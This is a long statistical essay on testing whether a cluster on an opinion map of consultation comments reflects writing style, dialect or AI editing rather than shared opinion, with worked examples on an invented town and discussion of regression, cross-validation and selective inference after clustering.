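The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the neighbourhood, and Blodgett and colleagues chose 10. In a six-word tweet, the neighbourhood therefore has twice the weight of the other five words together. A consultation comment usually has no location, and the model starts new texts with equal shares for the four categories, so a short comment made of common words tends to stay near equal shares and reveals very little. Texts that contain no word from the model's vocabulary get no score. *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022), which uses the same model, reports a small number of such tweets. An analyst has to treat comments like these as missing, not as scoring zero.

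### Does the score measure dialect?

The original checks on tweets were encouraging. Of 31 spellings that reflect known AAE pronunciations, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were associated with the African American category. The habitual "be" of AAE, as in "I be tripping", was about twelve times as common among authors with high African American scores as among authors with high white scores. However, this construction and two others became more common only up to a score of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, and then declined. Blodgett and colleagues suggest length may be the reason, since tweets in the top tenth of the scale averaged 7.1 words, compared with 9.4 across the whole scale. The most extreme scores may therefore go to short texts, which would make it harder to separate dialect from length in D.

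The classifier did poorly in a later test on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran it on C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. Three native speakers of the variety, all with a background in linguistics, then checked whether texts with high scores contained any of its features. They found some in 44.7 per cent of texts with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0 per cent of those with scores of 0.9 or more. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Few documents scored that high (120 in the whole collection), and web pages differ from tweets, so this doesn't show that the classifier fails on tweets. But consultation comments also differ from tweets, so a comment's score of 0.95 may be no better evidence of dialect than a score of 0.55.

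A more general weakness of classifiers that learn from location is that people in different places talk about different things. Dunn and Wong (2022), in *Stability of Syntactic Dialect Classification Over Space and Time*, found that a classifier trained on words could tell countries apart well, but mostly from place names, local organisations and public figures, including "jacinda" for New Zealand, so they studied grammar instead.

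In *Language, Place, and Social Media*, Wong (2026) found the same problem within one country. Wong trained classifiers to tell which of six New Zealand city forums a Reddit comment came from. New Zealand English varies little by region, so a classifier that relied on dialect should have performed poorly. One classifier had an average F1 score of 0.53 (F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect), while guessing among six equal groups would give about 0.17. Of the 60 most predictive words, 53 were names. Masking names with standard software reduced the score to 0.43, and adding 161,796 New Zealand street and place names to the software reduced it to 0.38. Much of the remaining signal came from local news. The words that identified Christchurch, which an earthquake damaged in 2011, included "quake" and "rebuild".

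On the invented map, a classifier trained on texts from the outer estates might learn the names of their bus routes and schools. It would give high "dialect" scores to people who complain about those bus routes in standard English. The analyst would wrongly conclude that D reflects a shared dialect rather than a shared opinion.

A safer approach is to count specific grammatical features. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) notes that linguists describe dialects as collections of correlated features, which speakers use to different degrees, and shows that software can recognise several such features reasonably well. This approach needs no personal data about the writers and separates a dialect's grammar from the topics its speakers discuss. The most useful training examples were pairs of sentences that differ in only one feature. The drawback for an opinion map is that each feature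 is rare, so an eight-word comment will usually contain none. Most regional varieties have no detector, so the analyst in the invented town would probably have to write a short list of local forms and ask local speakers to check it.

### Dialect is not error

Dialect and misspelling should be measured separately. A dialect follows rules, unlike typing errors, and language models treat the two differently. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, showed ten LLMs pairs of texts, one in standard German and one in a regional dialect such as Bavarian, and had the models assign adjectives to the two supposed writers. The models tended to link the dialect writer to words like "uneducated" or "careless".

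To check whether the models were only reacting to text that looked faulty, the researchers replaced the dialect text with a damaged version of the standard text. Each word had a 50 per cent chance of being damaged, either by a changed letter or by a changed, missing or extra word. The bias against dialect was stronger than the bias against damaged text for every trait except friendliness. The difference was significant in all models for "careless" and "rural", and in most models for the others. The result is most directly relevant to labelling, because the same associations could affect the name an LLM gives to a cluster of dialect comments. It does not show how dialect moves points on a map, because these LLMs are not embedding models.

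A spelling checker also misses much of what makes a text dialectal. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six LLMs and found that grammatical constructions, such as the double negative in "ain't nobody", were the strongest triggers of a preference for standard English. Most dictionaries include both words, so clusters with very different grammar could have the same error rate.

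### From a dialect score to a person

A dialect score is an estimate about a text, and the researchers who work with these scores warn against inferring the writer's ethnicity from it. Blodgett and colleagues call the link between the census figures and an author a "rough proxy". Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, describe tweets as "black-aligned" because people of other groups may have written some of them. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of software that detects emotions in text, states that not all Black people use the dialect and not everyone who uses it is Black. Deas and colleagues found that some texts resembling the dialect came from corporate social media accounts.

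Residents who answer a question about traffic haven't agreed to have their ethnicity inferred from their writing, and data protection law may restrict doing so. The inference could be wrong, and even if it is correct, it may expose something they chose not to mention. A council that is told cluster D is "the dialect cluster" could also easily take its members less seriously.

Refusing to measure dialect also carries a risk. If dialect caused the map to group speakers who shared no view, the map would misrepresent their opinions and nobody would find out. A reasonable compromise is to measure dialect only if there is a specific reason to suspect it, to count named grammatical features rather than ethnic categories, and to report cluster averages while deleting individual scores. Analysts can then tell the council that a certain construction is three times as common in D as elsewhere, without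 claiming anything about who D's members are.

### Comments written or edited with AI

All four features reflect a resident's style only if the resident chose the words. Residents can now ask a chatbot to write or tidy up a comment, and these two uses leave different traces. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared about 5,000 human texts with 40,000 written by eight LLMs and 273,000 human texts that LLMs had edited. A simple classifier using only 14 features of style separated AI-written from human texts with more than 90 per cent accuracy in most tests, but 79 per cent for one generator.

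AI-written and human texts differed most consistently in lexical diversity, which measures how varied the vocabulary is, and entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses its different words. On average, AI-written texts were two standard deviations higher in diversity and one higher in entropy. Readability scores did not matter consistently. Editing raised diversity only slightly and lowered entropy, and features of style were much worse at separating edited texts from unedited ones than AI-written texts from human ones.

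The texts in this study included encyclopedia articles and abstracts of scientific papers, but the two best features, lexical diversity and entropy, stop being useful on short comments. The simplest measure of lexical diversity divides the number of different words by the total number of words. All six words in "about time, trafic is a joke" are different, so it gets the highest possible score, as would almost any comment of that length. If no word repeats, the entropy of a text is the base-2 logarithm of its word count (2.6 for six words and 4.3 for 20), so it measures only length.

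Another common approach is to score how predictable each word is to a language model, because AI-written text tends to be more predictable. Skurla and colleagues found that once they used such scores, adding 26 features of style, including readability, made no reliable difference. However, the AI texts in their data come from a 2023 competition, and current models write differently.

Chatbot editing matters most for the test of D, because it removes the usual signs of style. If a resident would have written "trafic" but the chatbot corrects it, the error rate reflects the chatbot's spelling instead of the resident's. Editing may also remove dialect. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, all six models leaned towards standard English continuations even after text in African American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in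 my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The experiment tested how models continue a text, not how they edit one, but it suggests that editing would move comments written in dialect towards standard English.

AI can also create a shared style. If 50 residents, some on each side of the question, have the same chatbot write their comments, the comments may resemble each other in structure and phrasing. A stylistic cluster could then consist of long, fluent, correctly spelled comments, and an analyst who only looks for misspellings would miss it. Cluster B on the invented map therefore needs the same tests as cluster D.

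### Why short comments hide an effect of style

Random errors in a feature make its relationship with anything else look weaker than it is. If residents' true error rates have variance $\sigma_T^2$ and the measurement adds random error with variance $\sigma_E^2$, the reliability of the measure is

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

and a true correlation $r$ appears in the data as $r\sqrt{\lambda}$. Suppose that residents misspell 5 per cent of words on average, that their true rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that the correlation between a resident's true rate and some other quantity, such as closeness to the centre of D, is 0.5. The result then depends heavily on how much text each resident has written:

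| Words per resident | Standard error (points) | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.9 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

When comments are six words long, a substantial effect of spelling shrinks to a correlation of 0.20, which an analyst might dismiss. A weak result on short comments is therefore poor evidence that style is unimportant. Controlling for spelling has the same problem, because adjusting for a badly measured feature removes only part of its influence.

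The obvious remedy is to pool each resident's comments before computing the error rate. Pooling five comments of 20 words moves a resident from the second row of the table to the third. In the invented town everyone wrote one comment, but if the form had other open questions, the council could add those answers. Pooling assumes that people write in much the same way each time. Blodgett and colleagues let each tweet have its own mix of categories because some people switch between varieties, and pooling would average out those differences.

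Averages over a cluster are much more reliable than individual scores. If the 100 comments in D average eight words, the cluster contains 800 words, and the standard error of its error rate is less than one percentage point. The analyst can then establish that D's members misspell more words than other residents do, even with very little idea which members are poor spellers.

Measuring more text does not correct errors that lean in one direction. A checker that flags street names will still flag them in an 800-word sample, so the result will be more precise but still wrong. Language software is also systematically less accurate on some varieties of a language than on others. Blodgett and colleagues annotated 200 tweets by hand and found that a program that analyses sentence structure identified 80 per cent of the grammatical relations they had marked in tweets by white-aligned authors, but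 64 per cent in tweets by African American-aligned authors. A popular language detector labelled 13.2 per cent of tweets by African American-aligned authors as not English, compared with 7.6 per cent of tweets by white-aligned authors, although nearly all of the rejected tweets that the researchers checked were in English. A consultation tool that discards comments labelled as not English before it draws the map may therefore leave some dialect speakers out of every cluster.

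The best protection against such errors is to check a sample by hand. Someone who does not know which cluster each comment belongs to could mark the real spelling errors in 50 comments from D and 50 from the rest of the map, then compare them with the words the spell checker flagged. If the spell checker wrongly flags words twice as often in D, its mistakes cause part of the measured difference in error rates between D and the rest of the map.

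## How well does style predict who is in the cluster?

Suppose the analyst flags every comment on the invented map that has fewer than ten words and at least one misspelling. The flagged comments come from 70 of the 100 people in cluster D and 75 of the 500 in A, B and C. The odds of being in D are therefore 70 to 75 for a resident with a flagged comment and 30 to 425 for one without, and the odds ratio is (70/75) / (30/425) = 13.2.

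We can use the same counts to calculate the AUC of the flag alone. If we draw one member of D and one other resident at random, the member has the flag and the other resident doesn't in 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5 per cent of draws. In another 36 per cent, both have it or neither does, and these ties count half. The AUC is therefore 0.595 + 0.18 = 0.775.

The flag is much worse at picking out residents in D than these figures suggest, because 75 of the 145 residents it flags are in other clusters. It also loses information by using thresholds, such as counting a comment of nine words as short but not one of ten. A regression on the features themselves avoids this.

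### Fitting the model

The regression needs one row per participant, containing the participant's cluster and features such as the logarithm of the word count, the spelling error rate and the number of syllables per word. The analyst standardises each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that one unit means the same amount of spread for every feature. Logistic regression then models the probability $p_i$ that participant $i$ is in D:

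$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\beta_0+\beta_1z_{i1}+\dots+\beta_mz_{im}$$

$z_{i1}$ to $z_{im}$ are the participant's standardised features. Raising a feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of membership by $e^{\beta}$. If the only feature is the flag, left as 0 or 1, $\beta_0$ is −2.65 and $\beta_1$ is 2.58. The model then gives flagged residents a 48 per cent chance of being in D and the others a 7 per cent chance. The odds ratio is $e^{2.58}$, or 13.2, as before.

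The analyst should fit the same model to A, B and C, both to catch chatbot prose and because D attracted attention by looking the oddest of the four. Whatever looks most extreme usually does so partly by luck. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated this problem in *Inference conditional on selection*. They computed ordinary 90 per cent confidence intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten, for whichever candidate had scored highest. When the data contained no signal, fewer than 1 per cent of the intervals contained the true value.

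Four separate models can give one resident probabilities that add up to more than 1. The multinomial version fits all the clusters together:

$$p_{ic}=\frac{e^{\beta_{c0}+\beta_c\cdot z_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta_{k0}+\beta_k\cdot z_i}}$$

One cluster, say A, is the reference, with all its coefficients set to 0, so the coefficients for D describe how D's members differ from A's. Comparing D with a single cluster instead of with all the others combined matters if the others differ in style. If people in A and B write at length and people in C write briefly, D could differ sharply from the rest of the map but hardly at all from C.

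Logistic regression also assumes that the effects of the features add up. This assumption fails if D contains the comments that are both short and misspelled, while short correct comments and long misspelled ones are elsewhere. A more flexible model, such as gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees added together), can find combinations like this. If it predicts membership much better than the regression, the regression needs extra terms. But with only 100 members to learn from, the flexible model may well do worse.

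### Scoring it on people it has not seen

Testing a model on the people it was fitted to overstates how well it predicts. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the 600 residents into five groups of 120, each with 20 members of D, then fits the model to four groups and predicts the fifth, repeating this until each group has been predicted once. The means and standard deviations used for standardising must also come from only the four fitting groups. Repeating the procedure with new random groups shows how much the result depends on the division.

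AUC measures only how well the model ranks people. For the flag, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.82. Deviance also takes account of how confident the predictions were. Let $\hat p_i$ be the probability that the model gave to participant $i$'s actual status, in D or not, and let $\bar p_i$ be the probability without any features, which is 1/6 for members and 5/6 for everyone else. Then

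$$\text{deviance explained}=1-\frac{\sum_i\log\hat p_i}{\sum_i\log\bar p_i}$$

The flag explains 22 per cent of the deviance when scored on all 600 residents. On held-out people, the figure can be negative if the model's confident mistakes make it worse than no model. The flag seems like a strong predictor judged by its AUC of 0.775 and a weak one judged by the 22 per cent, so the analyst should report both.

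The coefficients need intervals too. The 95 per cent interval for the flag's odds ratio runs from 8.1 to 21.7, so the data are compatible with effects of quite different sizes. (How high an AUC must be before it counts against a cluster is a separate question, and a weak result on very short comments may only reflect badly measured features.)

### Small clusters, overlapping features and repeat commenters

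If D had ten members, seven of them flagged, the AUC would still be about 0.775, but its interval would run from roughly 0.63 to 0.92. Under a common rule of thumb, a model needs at least ten members per coefficient, so this one could include only one feature. If all ten members had the flag, the estimated odds ratio would be infinite. A penalty on large coefficients, as in ridge regression, keeps the estimates finite, but the analyst should still say that ten people are too few for a detailed account of their style.

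Correlated features cause a different problem. If length and spelling errors are the only features and have a correlation of $r$, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 1.67 for a correlation of 0.8. Both coefficients may then look insignificant even though the model predicts well. It helps to remove features one at a time and in groups, and compare the AUC. Suppose the AUC is 0.80 with all features, 0.79 without length, 0.79 without spelling and 0.62 without either. Length and spelling then carry nearly the same information about D, and you can't tell from the regression which of them matters.

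Some participants comment several times, and tools that split comments can put one person's points in different clusters. If nearly all of a person's points are in one cluster, the analyst can pool the person's text and keep one row. Otherwise each point needs its own row, and all of a person's rows must stay in the same cross-validation group so that the model can't learn the person's quirks from one comment and use them to classify another. Texts that several residents copied from a campaign website also belong in one group. Several rows from one person add less information than the same number of rows from different people. With $m$ rows per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective number of rows is the actual number divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$. For example, if $\rho$ is 0.5, 600 rows from 200 people carry about as much information as 300 independent rows.

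### Why a small p-value says little

The p-value for the association between the flag and membership of D is about 10⁻²⁷, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not truly differ. The clusters and the features come from the same comments, and style affects embeddings, so almost any region of the embedding space will contain more of some ways of writing than others. Even a p-value this small therefore doesn't prove that D reflects writing style.

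An arbitrary cut shows how easily this happens. Suppose the analyst picks any direction in the embedding space, lines up the 600 comments along it and calls the 100 at one end a cluster. Nobody would claim that these people share an opinion. If position along the line has some correlation with the logarithm of length, and both roughly follow a bell curve, length should predict membership of this fake cluster about this well:

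| Correlation with length | AUC | Typical p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.0009 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 10⁻¹⁹ |

At a correlation of 0.2, the direction shares only 4 per cent of its variation with length, but the p-value is already below 0.001. Larger correlations are realistic. Liu and Shu found a correlation of 0.52 for length under DeBERTa, which would give an AUC of about 0.76, almost the same as the flag's AUC for D.

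Statisticians use the term "double dipping" for forming groups and testing them on the same data. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, demonstrated the problem on 600 blood cells of a single type, with no known subgroups. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, sorted the cells into three clusters by the activity of 500 genes. An ordinary test of whether two clusters had the same average gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all three pairs. The algorithm had put unlike cells into different clusters, so the clusters' averages were bound to differ.

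Holding out some residents does not solve this problem. Gao, Bien and Witten also simulated data without any groups, clustered one half and assigned the other half to the nearest clusters. The ordinary test still went badly wrong on the second half, because the assignment had used those observations too. Similarly, cross-validation protects only against overfitting the regression, because a held-out resident's cluster label still depends on that resident's own comment.

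Their solution is to compare the observed difference only with data that would have produced the same clusters:

$$p=P\big(\lVert\bar X_1-\bar X_2\rVert\ge\lVert\bar x_1-\bar x_2\rVert\;\big|\;\text{the algorithm returns clusters 1 and 2}\big)$$

The left side of the inequality is the distance between the two cluster averages in hypothetical data with no true difference, and the right side is the distance in the real data. To calculate the probability, the researchers move the two clusters closer together or further apart and work out at which distances the algorithm would still find them. In one simulated example, the averages were 4 units apart and the algorithm found the clusters at any distance from 2.8 upwards, so the comparison leaves out shorter distances. The full calculation also holds a few other properties of the data fixed. For the blood cells, the corrected p-values were 0.20,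 0.27 and 0.70. When the researchers mixed 200 cells of each of three types, the corrected p-values stayed below 10⁻²⁷.

The correction can also miss real groups. On the bill and flipper lengths of 107 penguins, it correctly showed no significant difference between two clusters of the same species (p = 0.59, against 0.004 from the ordinary test). However, it also showed no significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level for three pairs of clusters that contained different species. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) reports a much more powerful test, but it adds randomness during the clustering, so it can't be used on a finished map.

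*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) later extended the method to k-means, the algorithm that many opinion maps use, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extended it to tests of one feature at a time. Neither fits the problem of D exactly, because both test the numbers that the algorithm clustered, and the spelling error rate is computed from the same text but is not one of those numbers. Each new clustering procedure also needs its own derivation, which Neufeld and colleagues describe as time-consuming, and none of these papers derives one for a pipeline that combines UMAP with HDBSCAN.

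Neufeld and colleagues also show that the problem is worst when the signal is weakest. Ordinary 90 per cent intervals for the difference between two clusters contained the true value 37 per cent of the time when the data had no signal and 91 per cent of the time when the signal was strong. The signal in clusters of short comments on a single question is presumably closer to weak than strong.

Another remedy is to divide the information in each observation, cluster on one part and test on the other. For numbers with a known amount of random noise, statisticians do this by adding more noise in a particular way. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that the result depends on a valid model of the data, and there is no agreed model for embeddings. If a consultation has two open questions, the analyst can do a cruder version by clustering the first answers and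 measuring style only in the second. This removes quirks specific to one comment, such as those caused by writing in a hurry, but lasting writing habits will still differ between regions of the map.

The test should check whether style predicts D better than it predicts other groups that one could have drawn on the same map. Even a valid test of whether D and the rest of the map write in exactly the same way would only reject a hypothesis that nobody seriously believes.

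### Two baselines

The easier baseline is to shuffle the cluster labels among the 600 residents, refit the model, record the held-out AUC and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The results should centre on about 0.5. For $n_1$ members and $n_0$ others, and scores without ties, their standard deviation is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}$$

When labels are shuffled, the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.032 for a cluster of 100 on the invented map and 0.092 for a cluster of ten. An AUC of 0.65 would be very unlikely for D if its labels were random, but a random group of ten would reach it about one time in twenty. Shuffling is a good guard against reading too much into small clusters. But it also destroys every connection between a comment and its label, so nearly any real cluster will have a higher AUC than shuffled labels produce, as would the fake clusters in the table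 above.

A more demanding baseline uses other partitions of the same embeddings with the same cluster sizes. Researchers who divide the surface of the brain into regions face a similar problem, because neighbouring points behave alike and any compact region looks coherent. Zhi, King and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating brain parcellations using the distance‐controlled boundary coefficient*, point out that random compact regions get fairly high silhouettes. On their measure, which corrects for this, common anatomical maps of the brain did no better than chance at predicting where function changes. *Connectivity-Driven Parcellation Methods for the Human Cerebral Cortex* (2018) compares each map with 1,000 rotated copies of itself, which keep the number and rough shape of the regions. The sizes must also match because a region with a single point is perfectly homogeneous, as *Construction and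 Evaluation of Hierarchical Parcellation of the Brain using fMRI* (2017) notes.

Comments are spread too unevenly through the embedding space for rotation to work, but an analyst can build partitions from neighbours. The analyst picks a comment at random and groups it with its 99 nearest neighbours, then forms groups of 120 and 180 in the same way from the remaining comments and leaves the last 200 together. The analyst fits the same regression to each group and repeats the procedure 1,000 times, using the version of the embeddings that the tool clustered. Suppose the fake groups of 100 have a median AUC of 0.66 and one in twenty reaches 0.74 (these figures are invented too). D's AUC of 0.775 is then unusual, but its lead over a typical group is about 0.12, less than half its lead over guessing.

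Such alternatives are a fair comparison because clusters often have no clear boundaries. In *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, Freyaldenhoven (2026) had an LLM describe the economies of 363 US metropolitan areas and grouped the embedded descriptions into five clusters with k-means. Across five embedding methods, 77 to 90 per cent of the variance remained within the clusters, and the largest cluster had 91 members with one method and 154 with another. Freyaldenhoven finds the clusters useful for modelling employment but does not claim that they match groups that already existed.

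About a sixth of the random starting points will fall in D, and those fake groups may simply be D with slightly different borders, so the analyst should report them separately. A more serious problem arises if style dominates the whole map. Every compact group will then have a distinctive style, and D will not stand out even though style shaped it. High AUCs for the fake groups therefore suggest a problem with the embedding model, and the analyst should report them alongside the comparison.

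The analyst could also adapt the measure of Zhi and colleagues into a check that needs no random partitions. In one of their random divisions, two points in the same region were on average 14.5 mm apart and two points in adjacent regions 25.5 mm apart, and this difference alone made regions look coherent. They therefore compare only pairs that are the same distance apart. On an opinion map, the analyst could compare style within pairs of comments that are equally far apart in the embedding space, some with both comments in D and some with one on each side of its border. If the pairs across the border differ no more in style than the pairs inside D, the border does not follow a break in style.

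### The closest published check

The nearest published work to this regression is Iakovlev and Littvay's *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026), which studies who really drafts political texts. They look for style and treat topic as the nuisance, the reverse of the problem with D. They also count how often each three-character sequence occurs in a text instead of using neural embeddings. These counts pick up spelling, punctuation and word endings by design, and the authors then use UMAP to draw a two-dimensional map from them.

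The researchers correlate six features with a map's two axes to check that the map does not merely sort texts by something superficial. The features are text length, sentence length, word length, sentiment, use of the passive voice, and clause linking (the ratio of conjunctions like "and" to conjunctions like "because"). The table gives the largest correlation with either axis, ignoring the sign.

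| Texts | Number | Text length | Sentence length | Strongest other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports for the US Congress, short format | 167 | 0.29 | 0.24 | clause linking, 0.63 |
| Reports for the US Congress, all formats | 1,109 | 0.11 | 0.11 | clause linking, 0.50 |
| Hungarian ombudsman's reports | 886 | 0.14 | 0.24 | sentiment, 0.19 |
| Donald Trump's campaign tweets | 4,000 | 0.35 | 0.48 | word length, 0.52 |
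| Donald Trump's speeches | 23 | 0.32 | 0.83 | sentiment, 0.87 |
| Viktor Orbán's speeches | 466 | 0.05 | 0.42 | sentiment, 0.30 |

The same kind of number can mean different things. Iakovlev and Littvay take the 0.63 for clause linking to reflect a habit of particular analysts, and so count it as a success. They take the correlations for the tweets as a sign that the map separates kinds of post rather than authors. In Trump's speeches, the high correlations go with a clean separation between scripted and improvised delivery. But a map can also follow a feature of style without containing a stylistic cluster. Orbán's speeches form no stable clusters, despite a correlation of 0.42 with sentence length.

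A feature can also identify a cluster's members without correlating with either axis, which is the main weakness of correlating features with axes. If D were in the middle of the map with longer comments on every side, length could have zero correlation with both axes and still identify D's members very well. A membership regression does not have this weakness. Iakovlev and Littvay also report significance tests on the map's coordinates, but call them descriptive only, because the coordinates have no meaningful units and UMAP makes the points depend on one another.

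A useful check for an opinion map is to compute its silhouette score twice, once with the reports grouped by author and once by official topic. On a map of 1,109 reports, the score was +0.41 for authors and −0.31 for topics. A negative score means that reports on a topic tend to lie closer to reports on some other topic than to each other. The comparison may not be quite even, since the author score covers only the eight most prolific analysts and the topic score appears to cover all the reports. But a second comparison also found that reports were more alike when they shared an author than when they shared a topic. Among 36 analysts who had written on several topics, two reports by one analyst on different topics had an average cosine similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.72 for two reports by different analysts on one topic.

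A result of +0.41 against −0.31 is excellent for identifying authors but would be alarming on an opinion map. The analyst in the invented town could label a sample of comments by position (for, against, for with exemptions) and by style (flagged or not), then compute a silhouette score for each set of labels on the embeddings that the tool clustered. If the style labels scored higher, the map would be arranged more by writing style than by opinion. The sizes of the published scores don't carry over to this test, because neural embeddings respond less to spelling and punctuation than character counts do.

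The tweets provide a more direct test. During the 2016 campaign, Trump usually used an Android phone and his staff an iPhone, and the device labels had a silhouette of 0.21 on the map. When Iakovlev and Littvay removed web links and redrew the map, the silhouette fell to 0.09, and removing hashtags as well reduced it to 0.08. Most of the apparent difference between the two writers therefore came from formatting. The compact clusters that remained consisted mainly of repeated content, especially the slogan "Make America Great Again", which was tweeted from both phones in nearly identical words. Template letters from a campaign could produce the same kind of cluster in a consultation, but there the shared wording would come with a shared opinion.

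## Does the cluster survive when style is held constant?

Style can predict who is in cluster D even if D's members also share an opinion. To find out whether they do, the analyst has to remove the differences in style and see how much of the cluster remains. On a finished map, the analyst can cluster only people who write alike, compare D's members with outsiders who write like them, or remove the measured style features from the embeddings.

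### Clustering people who write alike

The flag for short, misspelled comments divides the residents on the invented map into two bands: 145 with the flag, 70 of them in D, and 455 without it, 30 of them in D. The analyst can rerun the tool's clustering on only the 455 without the flag. If the tool uses k-means, D's old centre disappears along with most of its members. The remaining 30 will cluster together again only if they have something other than that style in common.

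Suppose k-means sorts the 455 into four roughly equal groups, and D's 30 members split 10, 8, 7 and 5 among them. Thirty people form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, of which 45 + 28 + 21 + 10 = 104, or 24 per cent, end up in the same group. Thirty people chosen at random would keep about 25 per cent of their pairs together, because the second person in a pair has a one in four chance of joining the first, so D has not survived as a cluster. If instead 27 members stay in one group and the other three go to one each of the other groups, 351 pairs (81 per cent) stay together.

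The chance level depends on the sizes of the new groups. If group $g$ contains a share $q_g$ of the people, a random pair stays together with probability about $\sum_g q_g^2$. For groups of 250, 120, 60 and 25, this probability is 39 per cent.

Even at 81 per cent, D may not have its own opinion. The group containing the 27 has about 114 people, so about 87 come from other clusters. If most of these come from A, D's unflagged members may agree with each other only because they agree with A. If they come from all three clusters and many ask for a car park at the edge of town, D was part of a larger group that the first map had split up. Reading 20 or 30 of the comments should usually be enough to tell.

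The 30 were also close together in the embedding space to begin with, and removing other people does not move them, so some will stay together whether or not they share an opinion. A fairer comparison is with the unflagged members of A, B and C in the same rerun, or with compact groups of 30 neighbours elsewhere on the map. Because the 30 started close together, scattering is more informative than staying together.

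The remaining 455 people are worth clustering into three groups as well as four. If only style made D a separate cluster, three groups may fit them better, and forcing a fourth will split people who agree.

Two bands hold style constant only roughly. A comment without the flag can be short and correctly spelled, or long and full of errors. If a feature is evenly spread and the analyst cuts it into $k$ equal bands, the variance inside each band is $1/k^2$ of the total, which is a quarter for two bands and 4 per cent for five. But five bands contain only 120 residents each, and five bands on each of two features make 25 cells averaging 24 residents. Banding therefore suits large maps and one or two features.

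### Comparing the old groups with the new

The share of pairs kept together describes a single cluster. For a whole map, analysts often use the *adjusted Rand index* (ARI), which measures how well two groupings of the same items agree, corrected for chance. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the numbers of pairs that each grouping puts together, $S$ the number that both put together, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Then

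$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\frac{1}{2}(S_1+S_2)-E},\qquad E=\frac{S_1S_2}{N}$$

$E$ is the value of $S$ to expect by chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

The ARI can be high even when a cluster has disappeared. Suppose the analyst removes style from the embeddings, sorts all 600 residents into three groups, and finds that A, B and C have kept all their members while D's 100 members have been split among them 50, 30 and 20. Then $S$ is 45,000, $S_1$ is 48,100, $S_2$ is 62,800 and $E$ is about 16,810, so the ARI is 0.73, which suggests a fairly stable map even though D no longer exists. Only 37 per cent of D's pairs are still together, compared with 35 per cent expected by chance. The analyst should therefore report the share of pairs kept for each cluster as well as the ARI.

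Neither number shows whether the new groups are better. *Purity* does, if somebody has labelled the comments by position without using the clusters. Each cluster is credited with its most common label:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_k\max_j n_{kj}$$

Here $n_{kj}$ is the number of comments in cluster $k$ with label $j$, and $n$ is the total number of comments. If D contains 50 supporters, 30 opponents and 20 people who want exemptions, it contributes 50 of its 100 comments. Purity tends to rise with the number of clusters and reaches 1 when every comment has its own cluster, so a fair comparison requires groupings with the same number of clusters. The ARI can also compare the clusters with the labels, and it corrects for chance.

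Silhouettes are a poor choice for a before-and-after comparison, because changing the embeddings changes the distances they use. The comment in D that lay 0.30 from its own cluster and 0.40 from the nearest other one had a silhouette of 0.25. If erasing a direction shortens both distances by 0.10, the silhouette rises to 0.33, although the gap is still 0.10 and no comment has changed group. The higher silhouettes that Lequeu and colleagues found after rewriting citizens' points have the same weakness, so their comparisons of pairs of texts are better evidence. An analyst can compute the before and after silhouettes on the original embeddings instead, but this favours the original groups, because the algorithm fitted them to those distances.

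### Matching members with outsiders

Matching leaves the clusters as they are. The analyst pairs each member of D with a resident from another cluster whose comment has nearly the same length and error rate, then checks whether the two groups hold different opinions. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) notes that researchers typically use matching when the characteristics and outcomes are well defined and few in number. A few stylometric features are therefore much easier to match on than whole texts.

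With more than two or three features, few residents match closely on all of them. The usual solution is to match on a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with these features belongs to the group. The regression that predicts membership of D from style already gives every resident such a score. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) warns that matching requires the true score, and that a score estimated from text as a proxy for an unobserved characteristic will generally leave some bias. This applies here because the errors in a six-word comment are a proxy for a resident's spelling habits.

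The embeddings can't be used to judge the outcome. A resident with a short, misspelled comment is outside D because the algorithm placed that comment closer to another cluster, so D's members will lie closer to each other than to their matched partners almost by construction. Somebody has to read the comments instead, without knowing which cluster they came from and preferably after a colleague has corrected the spelling.

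Suppose a reader does this for the 70 flagged members of D and 70 flagged residents from other clusters. If 36 members and 34 partners want the closure, D has no distinct position on it. If 41 members and only 9 partners ask for a car park at the edge of town, D has a demand that this way of writing does not explain. (All four counts are invented.)

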